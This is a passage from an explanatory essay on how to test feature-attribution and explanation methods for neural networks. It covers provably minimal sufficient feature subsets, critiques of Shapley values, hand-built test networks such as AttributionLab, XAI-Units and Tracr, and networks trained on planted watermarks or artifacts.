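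Under the baseline and probabilistic definitions, it is NP-hard even to find a subset whose size is guaranteed to be within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any ε above zero. Returning all n features is always within a factor of n, so in the worst case no fast method can guarantee a much better approximation than returning the whole input. A particular network may be much easier than the worst case.

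Marques-Silva's talk summarises how practical it is to find these subsets for different kinds of model. Decision trees have fast algorithms. For random forests and boosted trees, the search is hard in theory but efficient in practice. For neural networks, it was impractical in 2022 but had reached "some practical scalability" by 2024.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for finding provably smallest subsets in a kind of network that is easier to analyse, one that adds up the outputs of many small networks that each read one feature. For a positive prediction, the method first uses a verifier to bound how far each small network's output could fall if its feature changed within the domain. It sorts the features from the largest possible fall to the smallest, then searches for the smallest number of features to fix, starting from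 the top of the list.

Sorting matters because the falls add up. Suppose the total is 3 above the point where the prediction changes, and five features could lower it by 4, 2.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Fixing only the first leaves a possible fall of 4.3, which is more than 3. Fixing the first two leaves 1.5, so two features are enough. If greedy deletion frees the second feature first, it can't free any of the others, because even another 0.5 would bring the fall to 3.3. It ends with four features, and that set is also subset-minimal.

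Once the features are ordered, the number of verifier calls on the whole network grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Bassan and colleagues (2026) compared their method with greedy deletion on three tables of medical and credit data. The greedy deletion results below use the better of two feature orders, which tried to drop the least sensitive features first.

| Data | Average size, new method | Average size, greedy | Time, new method | Time, greedy |
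|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.00 | 16.27 | 36 s | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.76 | 3.82 | 133 s | 408 s |
| Home equity loans | 5.59 | 9.45 | 318 s | 250 s |

The new method found much smaller subsets on the breast cancer data but only negligibly smaller ones on the credit data. It was slower on the loan data, so the general claim that it substantially reduces computation time is too strong. However, it solves a harder problem than greedy deletion, which isn't designed to find the smallest subset.

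The same experiments show that sampling is a poor substitute for proof. When the team replaced each call to the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the search took five to seven seconds, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting subsets on the credit data and 25% on the loan data. The samples had missed narrow dips in the networks' outputs. These were small models of tabular data, and Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers don't yet scale to state-of-the-art networks. For the hospital's X-ray network, a user would have to accept a weaker definition or a very small domain.

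### Building the explanation into the network

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a network to return a subset along with each prediction, a method they call sufficient subset training. Because the network has to be trained this way, the method can't explain a network that already exists.

The network has an extra output between 0 and 1 for each feature, and features with a value of at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, each input goes through the network twice, first whole and then with everything outside the subset replaced. Training rewards accurate predictions, agreement between the two passes and small subsets. The replacement values depend on the definition of sufficiency: a fixed baseline, random values, or small changes chosen to disrupt the prediction as much as possible.

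On photographs from ImageNet, the team compared this network with an ordinary one explained by Anchors and SIS. They tested each subset by attacking the pixels outside it.

| Method | Pixels in subset | Subsets that survived the attack | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 20.29% | 88.94% | 119 s |
| SIS | 0.15% | 77.32% | 262 s |
| Sufficient subset training | 0.46% | 80.88% | about 0.0001 s |

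The method's clearest advantage is speed, since it produces the subset along with the prediction. It lowered accuracy by 4.7% on ImageNet, but by less than 1% on two text datasets. The survival rates do not prove that the subsets are sufficient, because a stronger attack might break more of them.

The comparison also uses different networks, and only the new method's network was trained on partly replaced inputs. Its subsets may therefore be sufficient more often because the network handles replacements better, not because the subsets are better chosen. On film reviews, SIS did about as well with an ordinary network. With mask tokens in place of the other words, its subsets contained 23% of the words and were sufficient 97.9% of the time, against 29% and 98.1% for the new method. On a dataset of sentence pairs, SIS subsets were sufficient 49% of the time, against 96% for the new method, but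 the new method kept three times as many words.

On handwritten digits, subsets averaging 0.65% of the image were sufficient 99% of the time when the other pixels had random values. That is about five pixels out of 784, too few for a person to recognise a digit. The network may have learned to use its own selection of pixels as a code for the digit. If so, the subsets would still be sufficient for this network, but they would show little about how a network without this training recognises digits.

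### Do Shapley values mislead?

Marques-Silva, Huang and their colleagues use provable subsets to argue against Shapley values. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient subset, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that an irrelevant feature can get a higher Shapley value than one the prediction needs.

Marques-Silva's talk includes an example with two features, each 0 or 1. With one choice of its adjustable constant, the model returns these values:

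| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the input (1, 1), x₁ guarantees an output of 1 whatever x₂ is, and {x₁} is the only minimal sufficient subset. To compute the Shapley values, we treat an unknown feature as equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average output is 0.5 when neither feature is known. If we learn x₁ first, the average rises to 1 and x₂ adds nothing. If we learn x₂ first, the average rises to 1.5, and x₁ then lowers it to 1. Averaging each feature's contributions over the two orders gives a Shapley value of (0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0 for x₁ and (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 for x₂.

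Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one (ignoring signs) on at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs, though, and based on their counts, this happened on about 10% of inputs overall. An irrelevant feature outranked all the others in 1.9% of functions and on about 0.16% of inputs.

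One of those functions returns 1 only if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. On (0, 0, 0, 0) it returns 0, and the only minimal subset is {x₂, x₃, x₄}. But x₁ gets a Shapley value of 0.172, while the other three get −0.120 each. Learning that x₁ is 0 raises the probability of an output of 1 from 3/16 to 3/8, so x₁ gets a positive value for making the prediction of 0 less likely. This also shows that fixing one more feature can make a prediction less likely to hold, so greedy deletion can fail under the probabilistic definition too. Marques-Silva and Huang reject the defence that the signs explain the ranking, because x₁ plays no role in fixing or changing this prediction. They conclude that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed".

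The natural reply is that the two kinds of explanation answer different questions, as Camburu and colleagues had argued with the film reviews. Marques-Silva and Huang define relevance only in terms of what guarantees the prediction being explained. In the two-feature model, x₂ moves the output from −2 to 2 whenever x₁ is 0, so the model does rely on x₂. The subset {x₁} would mislead an auditor who asked whether the model ever uses x₂, while x₂'s Shapley value of 0.5 would correctly suggest that it does. Marques-Silva himself notes that Shapley values come from axioms and have no immediate relationship with minimal subsets.

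This reply answers only part of the criticism. Marques-Silva and Huang quote a 2010 paper by Strumbelj and Kononenko, which claimed that any effect a feature might have on the output would show up in its score. The zero score for x₁ refutes that claim, because x₁ determines the prediction and its effects cancel out in the score. But Marques-Silva and Huang's examples show that Shapley values are flawed in general only if importance has to mean membership in a minimal provable subset, which no example can establish.

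### Shapley values for sufficiency

Marques-Silva says that Shapley's theory is sound and that the fault lies in v(S), which for SHAP is an average output. His own remedy therefore keeps the Shapley formula and replaces v(S). His first replacement is the probability that the prediction stays the same when only S is fixed. In the two-feature example, this probability is 1 if S contains x₁ and 0.5 otherwise, so x₁ gets a score of 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. But for a model that returns only 0 or 1, the change at most reverses the signs of the scores, and the ranking in the four-feature example stays the same.

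The full correction sets v(S) to 1 if S is provably sufficient and to 0 if it isn't. A feature that belongs to no minimal subset cannot turn an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so its score is zero. Every relevant feature gets a positive score. For "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" on (1, 1, 1), the scores are 2/3 for x₁ and 1/6 each for x₂ and x₃. These scores combine all the minimal subsets into one ranking of the features, which is useful when there are too many subsets to read.

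Like minimal subsets, they can also miss features that a model uses only when others are missing. In the first film review, "good" gets a corrected score of zero, although the program would use it if "nice" were missing. Changing v(S) changes what the scores measure, much as changing the removal rule does.

Proving sufficiency repeatedly is unrealistic for a complex model, so Marques-Silva and his colleagues built nuSHAP, a prototype that estimates the corrected scores from data. Like other Shapley estimators, it samples random orders of the features. To decide whether a set of features is sufficient, it searches a sample of inputs, such as the training data, for one that matches the explained input on that set but gets a different prediction. If it finds none, it treats the set as sufficient.

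In the talk, Marques-Silva compared the top features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, scoring their overlap from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. The average ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises to 0.0 for an image network that reads handwritten digits. Marques-Silva concludes that SHAP produces results of very poor quality. But the two tools have different targets, so we should expect low overlap even if both estimate their targets perfectly. An earlier comparison by Marques-Silva and Huang is better evidence of poor estimation, because it found little or no correlation between SHAP's scores and exact Shapley values.

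Relying on a sample also weakens the claim that nuSHAP is rigorous. One example in the talk has seven sampled inputs with four features each, and the explained input is (1, 1, 1, 1). The sample-based test counts {x₂, x₄} as sufficient because no other input in the sample has a 1 in both positions. But a model that returns x₁ would give the same seven predictions, and fixing x₂ and x₄ does not determine that model's output. The problem is likely to be worse for inputs with many features, since a few exact pixel values may rule out every other image in the sample.

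## Testing on models written by hand

Anyone can read the film program's rules, but gradient methods and class activation maps can't explain the program because they only work on neural networks. To test these methods, one can write a rule directly into a network's weights instead of training it. This gives the strongest form of known reliance, since nobody has to infer what the network learned.

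### Building a rule out of ReLUs

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built image networks this way from small parts. One part checks whether a whole number x is greater than a chosen number i:

Gᵢ(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

If x is i or less, both inner terms are 0. If x is greater than i, the first term is exactly 1 more than the second, so the output is 1. Two of these parts make a detector for a single number N, which computes ReLU(Gₙ₋₁(x) − Gₙ(x)) with n = N. For N = 5, it works like this:

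| x | Greater than 4 | Greater than 5 | Equal to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A pixel's colour is three whole numbers, for red, green and blue. To detect a colour, the network adds the outputs of three number detectors, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 only if all three numbers match. Further layers add up these outputs over the image to count the pixels of each colour. One network built from these parts has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as a small standard image network has.

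Zhang and colleagues show why designing only the images and training a network on them, though easier, isn't enough. They made two training images, each with one shape in the centre and another near the edge, and trained a network until it classified both correctly. The network still got both right when shown only the edge shapes, but it got just one right when shown only the central shapes, which is no better than guessing.

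They conclude that the network completely ignored the centre. That is slightly too strong, because the central shapes could have changed the network's scores without changing its decisions. Two training images are also too few to show how often this happens. But the experiment shows that perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network uses every feature its designers intended it to use.

### Counting colours

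In the main AttributionLab test, each image has four patches on a dark grey background. Each patch has its own colour, but about half its pixels, chosen at random, are background grey. The task is to identify the colour with the most pixels. The correct explanation is a mask that gives 1 to every pixel of the winning colour, −1 to every pixel of the other three colours, and 0 to the background. The other colours get −1 because adding one of their pixels lowers the probability of the winning colour.

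Zhang and colleagues scaled each explainer's scores to lie between −1 and 1 and compared their absolute values with the mask. Precision is the share of the total that falls on relevant pixels, and recall is the average over those pixels. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and an explainer needed an F1 of at least 0.5 to pass. Because every relevant pixel should get the same score, an explainer can fail even if it finds exactly the right pixels. If it gives one of 100 relevant pixels a score of 1 and the other 99 a score of 0.1, precision is 1 but recall is 0.11, so F1 is 0.20.

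| Method | Result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Passed only when signs were ignored | Relevant pixels often got the wrong sign |
| LIME | Depended on how software divided the image into segments | All pixels in a segment share one score |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Passed with a grey baseline, failed with a black one | The network wasn't designed for black pixels |
| Grad-CAM | Passed on positive evidence | Stretching the map to full size blurs it |
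| ExPerturb | Passed on positive evidence | The map includes irrelevant pixels |
| IBA | Passed on positive evidence | Can't show negative evidence |

DeepSHAP is a fast approximation to Shapley values for neural networks. ExPerturb searches for a mask over the image, and IBA restricts the information that passes through the network's inner layers. Grad-CAM, ExPerturb and IBA can't show negative evidence, so Zhang and colleagues tested them only on the winning colour. They also blurred the correct mask to allow for the methods' coarse maps.

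The black baseline failed because the researchers had designed the network to simulate off-distribution behaviour. Any colour other than the four patch colours and the grey background switches on extra channels with random connections to the counting layers. Black (0, 0, 0) therefore makes the network's output unpredictable, even though a person would hardly notice the difference from the grey (20, 20, 20). DeepSHAP also used a black baseline, and the researchers don't report a run with a grey one, so its sign errors may come from the baseline as well as from the method.

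LIME did best with segments from SAM, a large segmentation model. With those it would have passed at a threshold of 0.6, while with segments from Felzenszwalb, another segmentation method, it failed at 0.5. But the pixel mask limits LIME's score. Even if the segments match the patches perfectly, about half the pixels in each are background, so precision can't be much above 0.5, or F1 much above 0.67.

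An explainer could also pass without running the network. If it gave 1 to every pixel that wasn't grey, it would get a perfect score when signs are ignored, and it would pass on positive evidence for any image in which the winning colour has more than a third of the coloured pixels. Integrated gradients with a grey baseline has a similar advantage, because it always gives grey pixels zero. Zhang and colleagues claim only that a failure shows that a method doesn't work on every network of a given kind.

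### One behaviour at a time

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where each test checks one small piece of behaviour. They paired artificial datasets with hand-set networks, including these:

- Interaction: the weight of a continuous feature depends on a yes-or-no feature. Salary might count differently for old and young credit applicants, for example.
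- Conflict: a yes-or-no feature cancels a continuous one. A normal temperature, for instance, is weak evidence of health in a patient who has just taken a drug that lowers it.
- Meaningful zero: a feature matters when its value is 0, as a heart rate would.
- Discontinuity: the slope changes suddenly, as it does for ReLU(x − 100) at x = 100.
- Logic: the network computes AND or OR over several yes-or-no features.

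The expected scores come from setting features to a baseline, usually zero, and recording how much the output changes. For AND and OR, a different rule divides the change equally among the features responsible for the result. The table shows the average squared difference between each method's scores and the expected ones. One method in the table, DeepLIFT, passes differences from a baseline back through the network.

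| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Conflict | Meaningful zero | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LIME, no penalty | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

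Every method in the table handles a weighted sum, but none handles conflict perfectly. In a conflict, the hand-set network's hidden units have zero gradient, so the gradient methods give zero to both features. Lee and colleagues attribute the errors of LIME and KernelSHAP to their use of linear fits. The linear fit can't fully explain KernelSHAP's errors, because it gives exact Shapley values if it uses every mask. On AND, KernelSHAP's error was 0.355, while that of sampled Shapley values was 0.010. With the same baseline, these two methods have the same target, so the gap comes from estimation.

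The perfect scores for the meaningful zero are weak evidence that the methods handle it correctly. Lee and colleagues say that an explainer should ideally give this feature a nonzero score when its value is 0. But they define the expected score by replacing the feature with 0, which changes nothing, so the expected score is also zero and a method that misses the feature's effect in the same way passes.

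The discontinuity unit measures how much an explanation changes when the input barely changes, and it has no expected scores. As x goes from just under 100 to 100.01, the output of ReLU(x − 100) rises from 0 to 0.01, while gradient × input jumps from 0 to 100.01. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 rises only to 0.01. Sampled Shapley values were the most stable on this unit, with a sensitivity of 0.825, compared with 1.896 for each of the three gradient-based methods. An explainer that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable, so stability on this unit doesn't show that an explanation is correct.

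### The same unit under two targets

Knowing a network's computation isn't enough to determine what scores its features should get. For example, an interaction unit might give x a weight of 1 when c is 0 and a weight of 3 when c is 1. If x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6. Changing c to 0 reduces the output to 2, and changing x to 0 makes it 0 whatever c is.

XAI-Units removes x first and then c. Removing x lowers the output from 6 to 0, and removing c then changes nothing, so the expected scores are 6 and 0. Other rules give different answers for the same network:

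| Target | x | c |
|---|---|---|
| Remove x, then c | 6 | 0 |
| Remove c, then x | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 2 |

An explainer that returned the exact Shapley values would have a squared error of 4 on this test. If the tester had chosen Shapley values as the target, that explainer would have no error and gradient × input, which returns (6, 0), would have an error of 4, but nobody would have learned anything new about the network.

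The order in which features are removed also differs between units. For conflicts, XAI-Units removes the cancelling feature first. Suppose x = 2 would raise the output by 2, but c cancels it. The expected scores are then 2 for x and −2 for c, while the Shapley values are 1 and −1. Exact Shapley values would therefore have a quarter of the squared error of an explainer that gave both features zero, as the gradient methods did. The measured errors were 0.055 for sampled Shapley values and 0.175 for the gradient methods, a ratio of about 0.31. If the other conflicts work the same way, most of the error for sampled Shapley values comes from the choice of expected scores, and more samples wouldn't remove it.

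AttributionLab's masks have the same problem. In its second task, the network counts white pixels and returns the remainder after dividing by 30, and the mask marks every white pixel as relevant. With 90 white pixels, the output is 0, the same as for a black image. The white pixels' Shapley values must be equal and sum to zero, so each is zero. But removing any one white pixel changes the output from 0 to 29. An exact Shapley explainer would fail on this image, even though the network counts every white pixel.

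Scoring each explainer against its own exact target would be fairer, and it is feasible for most of the XAI-Units datasets because they have only ten features.

### One rule, several networks

A written rule also doesn't specify how the network behaves on inputs that the rule doesn't cover. In the interaction unit, c is always 0 or 1, but integrated gradients passes through every value in between. Three networks can compute the same rule on every valid input, yet switch the weight of x from 1 to 3 at different values of c. If the weight jumps as soon as c rises above 0, integrated gradients gives scores of (6, 0). If it jumps at 0.5, the scores are (4, 2), and if it jumps just before 1, they are (2, 4).

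Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, found something similar in language networks set by hand. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory. Hao wrote two LSTMs that check whether a string contains an "a" followed at any distance by a "b", or one of three other such pairs. The two networks classify every string identically, but one keeps counts of the symbols and pairs it has seen, while the other moves between a fixed set of states.

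The explanations differed greatly between the two networks. On the state-based network, the plain gradient, gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation gave a score only to the last symbol when explaining the predicted class. To compare the methods, Hao repeatedly deleted the symbol with the highest score until no pair was left. With integrated gradients, this required deleting 47.5% of the string on the counting network, close to the best possible 42.7%, but 94.9% on the state-based network, about the same as when deleting symbols at random.

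Hao also varied how steeply the counting network's units respond. Three versions that behaved almost identically on real strings got visibly different integrated gradients. The networks differ on the artificial inputs between the baseline and the string, so this doesn't violate implementation invariance. But a user who cares only about real strings would see three different explanations of what is, in practice, the same classifier.

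Hao concludes that attribution heat maps deserve scepticism, but some of the failures depend on what Hao expected the maps to show. The string "aacb" contains two "a"s before the "b", and Hao expected both to get a score. On the counting network, occlusion gave each "a" zero, because deleting either one leaves the other. If the output is 1 when an "a" comes before a "b" and 0 otherwise, the Shapley values are 2/3 for "b" and 1/6 for each "a". Occlusion is right that neither "a" is necessary on its own, so its zeros are wrong only if the scores were meant to measure something other than necessity.

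### Programs compiled into transformers

Setting weights by hand gets harder as networks grow. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automates it for transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. The user writes a short program in the language RASP. Tracr turns the program into a graph of operations, translates each operation into a piece of a transformer, and assembles the pieces into layers of weights. The paper's example programs sort numbers and check whether brackets match.

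Lindner and colleagues suggested using these networks to test gradient-based attribution. No published study seems to have done this yet. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a set of 121 RASP programs and another of 86 programs with compiled transformers, but it studies the networks' internal mechanisms rather than attribution scores for their inputs.

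A test of input attribution on these networks would also need a stated rule for how to remove a token. One Tracr program computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". After "xacx" the share is 2/4. If we replace the "a" with another letter that isn't "x", the share stays the same, so "a" looks irrelevant. If we delete the "a", the share rises to 2/3.

Compiled transformers may also be unrepresentative of trained ones. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) points out that RASP assumes a form of attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, which ordinary transformers aren't known to reproduce exactly. Tracr supports only part of RASP for this sort of reason. It also reserves separate space inside the network for every variable in the program, whereas trained networks tend to pack many variables into the same space. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing their networks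 to make them more realistic, and the set of 86 programs uses a different compression method for the same purpose.

### Does failing a simple case matter?

Trained networks often have several ways to reach the same answer, while a hand-set network may have only one. An explainer could therefore fail on a hand-set network because one unit's output is flat, but still work on a trained network where other units carry the same information. XAI-Units gives some evidence of this. On conflicts, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-set networks but 0.060 on networks trained on the same data. Lee and colleagues speculate that the trained networks spread the conflict over many units.

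The comparison is confounded because the expected scores describe the rule, which the trained networks had learned imperfectly. The difference is also reversed in another case, where integrated gradients had no error on the hand-set interaction networks and an error of 0.084 on the trained ones.

Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that fails under controlled conditions can't be relied on elsewhere. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that a method works on any network, since one counterexample refutes that claim. It is a weaker answer to someone who claims only that the method works on a particular X-ray network, and weaker still if the method failed because the test used a bad baseline or judged the method against a target it wasn't designed to recover.

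The reply is most convincing for software errors. In one XAI-Units test, some features add the same amount to every class's logit, so they can't affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT should give them zero, but the version in Captum, a widely used library of explainers, had an average squared error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the probabilities, although the original method applies it to the logits. When they applied the step to the logits, the error fell to zero. On the trained networks, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so someone who tested it only on those networks would probably have missed the fault.

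## Testing on networks trained to rely on a planted feature

A network with hand-set weights may behave unlike any network that learned from data. To get known reliance in a trained network, researchers can alter the training data so that only one feature predicts the label well, and then train an ordinary network on it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Plant a feature that predicts the label, such as a watermark on every X-ray labelled "cancer".
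2. Weaken every other route to the label, so that no network can do well by looking at the lungs.
3. Train the network as usual.
4. Prove that the network uses the planted feature.
5. Run the explainers and check whether they give the feature credit.

The second step is easy to skip. If the watermark and a visible tumour both predict the label, the network may learn either or both, so we don't know what a correct explanation should highlight.

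### Making the watermark necessary

Zhou and colleagues change the labels so that a network needs the watermark to reach full accuracy. With two classes, they keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then add the watermark to the images whose new label is "cancer". A network that reads the lungs perfectly but ignores the watermark is right with probability r, or 1 − r if it predicts the opposite of what the lungs show. Its best possible accuracy is therefore max(r, 1 − r), which is 80% when r = 0.8. When r = 0.5, the new labels are random, and nothing in the original image helps predict them. The watermark matches the new labels exactly, so a network that uses it can reach 100%.

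A network whose expected accuracy is above the ceiling must be using the watermark. On a finite test set, a network that ignores the watermark could still beat the ceiling by luck. If p* is the ceiling and the network gets m of N test images right, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is at most

Σ C(N, n) · p*ⁿ · (1 − p*)^(N − n), summed over n from m to N.

Low values of r make the evidence much stronger. Suppose a network gets 190 of 200 test images right. With r = 0.5, the probability of this happening by luck is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which effectively rules luck out. With r = 0.9, the ceiling is 90% and the probability is about 0.8%, so a researcher who trained 100 such networks could expect up to one to pass by luck.

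The proof doesn't require an explainer or an inspection of the network's weights. However, the labels no longer have much to do with cancer, and the hospital will use a different network. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real network, developers train one that must use a known feature and see whether their explainer finds it.

### Giving credit for something that isn't there

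A network can also use the absence of a feature. Suppose images labelled "cancer" have a watermark at the top and the others have one at the bottom. The network could classify an image as healthy because its top edge is empty. An explainer that highlighted this edge would be right, but it would fail a test that accepted only the watermark in the image as the correct answer.

Zhou and colleagues therefore accept credit anywhere that any of the manipulations could have changed, whichever one they applied to that image. If only the "cancer" images have a watermark, the place where it would have been also counts in the healthy images. If the watermark's position varies within a rectangle, the whole rectangle counts.

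Their score is the attribution percentage, which is the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls inside this region F:

Attr%(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over the features in F, divided by Σ |sᵢ| over all features.

If the network uses nothing outside the region, the attribution percentage should be close to 100%. Random scores would give a percentage roughly equal to the region's share of the image, so 40% is a poor result if the region covers 40% of the pixels but a good one if it covers 2%.

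When the region is small, the attribution percentage can be low even if the heat map highlights the region clearly. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of an image, and each pixel inside it gets a score of 1 while each pixel outside gets 0.05. The watermark would be obvious in the heat map. But the faint scores cover 19 times as many pixels, so the attribution percentage is only 5 / (5 + 4.75), or 51%.

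### What the image explainers found

The main experiment used photographs of easily confused bird species. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on a random pair of species with r = 0.5. They planted one of five artifacts in the images of one class: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of random pixels. Test accuracy was above 95% in 70% of the runs, and they scored the explanations only for these networks, since the others had not been shown to depend so heavily on the artifact.

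None of the five explainers (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to an attribution percentage of 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image, which is about three times as much attribution per pixel inside the region as outside it. This is clearly better than chance, but someone who didn't know where to look might not pick out the artifact from that contrast. The results also depended on which artifact was present, which a user wouldn't know in advance.

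SHAP here means GradientSHAP, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, in this case the test images. The result is weak evidence about KernelSHAP or exact Shapley values.

Explainers usually identified a watermark's presence more easily than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and predicts the other class if there is none. They add that LIME can easily hide a watermark by blanking out a patch, but can hardly create one. The removal rule causes this problem. If we replace missing patches with grey, no combination of patches will contain a watermark that the original image lacked, so even exact Shapley values would give the empty region no credit for the missing watermark. Pasting in patches from other images could reveal the region's role, because some of those images have the watermark.

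A good explainer should also find an artifact that is hard to see, if the network uses it. Zhou and colleagues varied the size of the watermark and the strength of the other artifacts. SHAP gave watermarks more credit as they became more visible, and no other combination of method and artifact showed a consistent trend. People can often spot an obvious watermark without help, so they most need an explainer for the less visible ones, where SHAP was least useful.

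In another experiment, they make the original features informative again by raising r from 0.5 to 1. The exact credit the artifact deserves is then unknown, but they derive a lower limit from Shapley values for the network's accuracy. For a perfect network with r = 0.8, accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the artifact, and at most 0.8 with the bird alone. Adding the artifact first raises accuracy by 0.5, and adding it after the bird raises accuracy by at least 0.2. The average is at least 0.35 out of a total gain of 0.5, so the artifact's share is at least 70%. The general lower limit is 1.5 − r.

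SHAP's scores fell as r rose for watermarks, but not for the other artifacts. Zhou and colleagues find it concerning that many explainers are inconsistent with the Shapley axioms. I think this overstates the problem, because the limit concerns a different quantity. The limit comes from dividing up accuracy over a whole dataset and removing features by withholding information, as the conditional rule does. The explainers divide up the output for one image, and the attribution percentage then drops the signs, so an explainer could estimate its own target perfectly and still fall outside the limit.

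### Attention weights and selected words

For text, Zhou and colleagues used beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only the articles then predict the label.

They first tested the network's attention weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much each position in the text contributes to the network's summary of it. People often read these weights as attributions. The network's accuracy was above 97%, but articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely better than chance given that they made up 7.9% of the words. One likely reason is that this network, an LSTM, mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention, so the weight on "beer" can carry information about the "the" in front of it.

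In a harder version, the articles in the first half of each review depended on the label, and those in the second half were decoys, all changed to one article chosen at random. In one run, the network put nearly all its attention on the informative articles. That run alone would have made attention look reliable, but Zhou and colleagues then trained ten more networks. Over the 11 runs, the informative articles made up 4.1% of the words and got 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. Some networks must have given them almost no attention, although all the networks were about equally accurate.

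They also tested rationale models, in which one network selects some of the words and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. They measured precision, the share of selected words that are informative, and recall, the share of informative words that the model selected. Without decoys, both scores were nearly as high as possible in all but one setting, where the model tended to select the first few words of the review.

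With decoys, the models still selected almost nothing but articles, but one of the two types of model often left out informative articles and included decoys. The second network receives only the selected words, so its prediction can't depend on anything else. But the prediction need not depend on all of them, so a reader may wrongly conclude that the decoys mattered.

Recall is appropriate here only if the explanation should list every informative word. If a review contains eight articles and the network can get the label from any one of them, each article is a minimal sufficient subset. An explainer that correctly returned one would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/8. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by requiring a good explanation to include at least one article and treating full recall as desirable but not required.

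### Planting a feature without blocking the alternatives

Two earlier image tests did not change the labels. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their benchmark, BAM, has 1,000 images for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images.

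BAM relies only on the object mattering more to the object network than to the scene network, so it doesn't require knowing how much credit the object should get. To check this, Yang and Kim removed the objects, and the object network's accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing. The scene network's accuracy also fell to about that level when they replaced the scene with grey. The object network still did well without the scene, and the scene network still did well without the objects.

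They used three scores:

- Model contrast: how much more attribution the object gets from the object network than from the scene network.
- Input dependence: how often the scene network's explanation gives a region less attribution when it contains a pasted object than when it contains the original scene.
- Input independence: how often a region's attribution stays about the same after adding a dog-like patch that leaves the output almost unchanged.

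Grad-CAM had the best model contrast of the methods that score pixels. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that ignores negative signals, gave similar explanations whatever the network was trained to do, and kept outlining the dog's edges. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on input dependence. Most of the other methods failed on input independence for over 80% of images. The plain gradient did well on the last two scores but badly on model contrast, so the best method depends on which mistake a user most wants to avoid.

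The last score can penalise correct explanations. Yang and Kim adjusted the patch until adding it barely changed the output, but parts of the patch might still have strong effects that cancel, like the good smell and the bad taste in the beer review. They counted only positive attributions, so an explainer that correctly showed both effects could appear to highlight something irrelevant.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues made a stronger claim about what the correct explanation is in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They placed all the birds in a dataset on a sky background and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images identified the correct class for 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them. The researchers concluded that it had learned to rely on the background, and compared the outputs of 15 explainers with a mask that gave all the credit to the background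 and none to the animal.

Zhou and colleagues object that a network may still use the animal even if the background is enough. They trained a network on the same data, and it was highly accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together. If either is enough, the Shapley values divide the credit equally, and the mask is wrong. They also point out that blanking out a dog leaves a dog-shaped hole, and its outline can give away the label.

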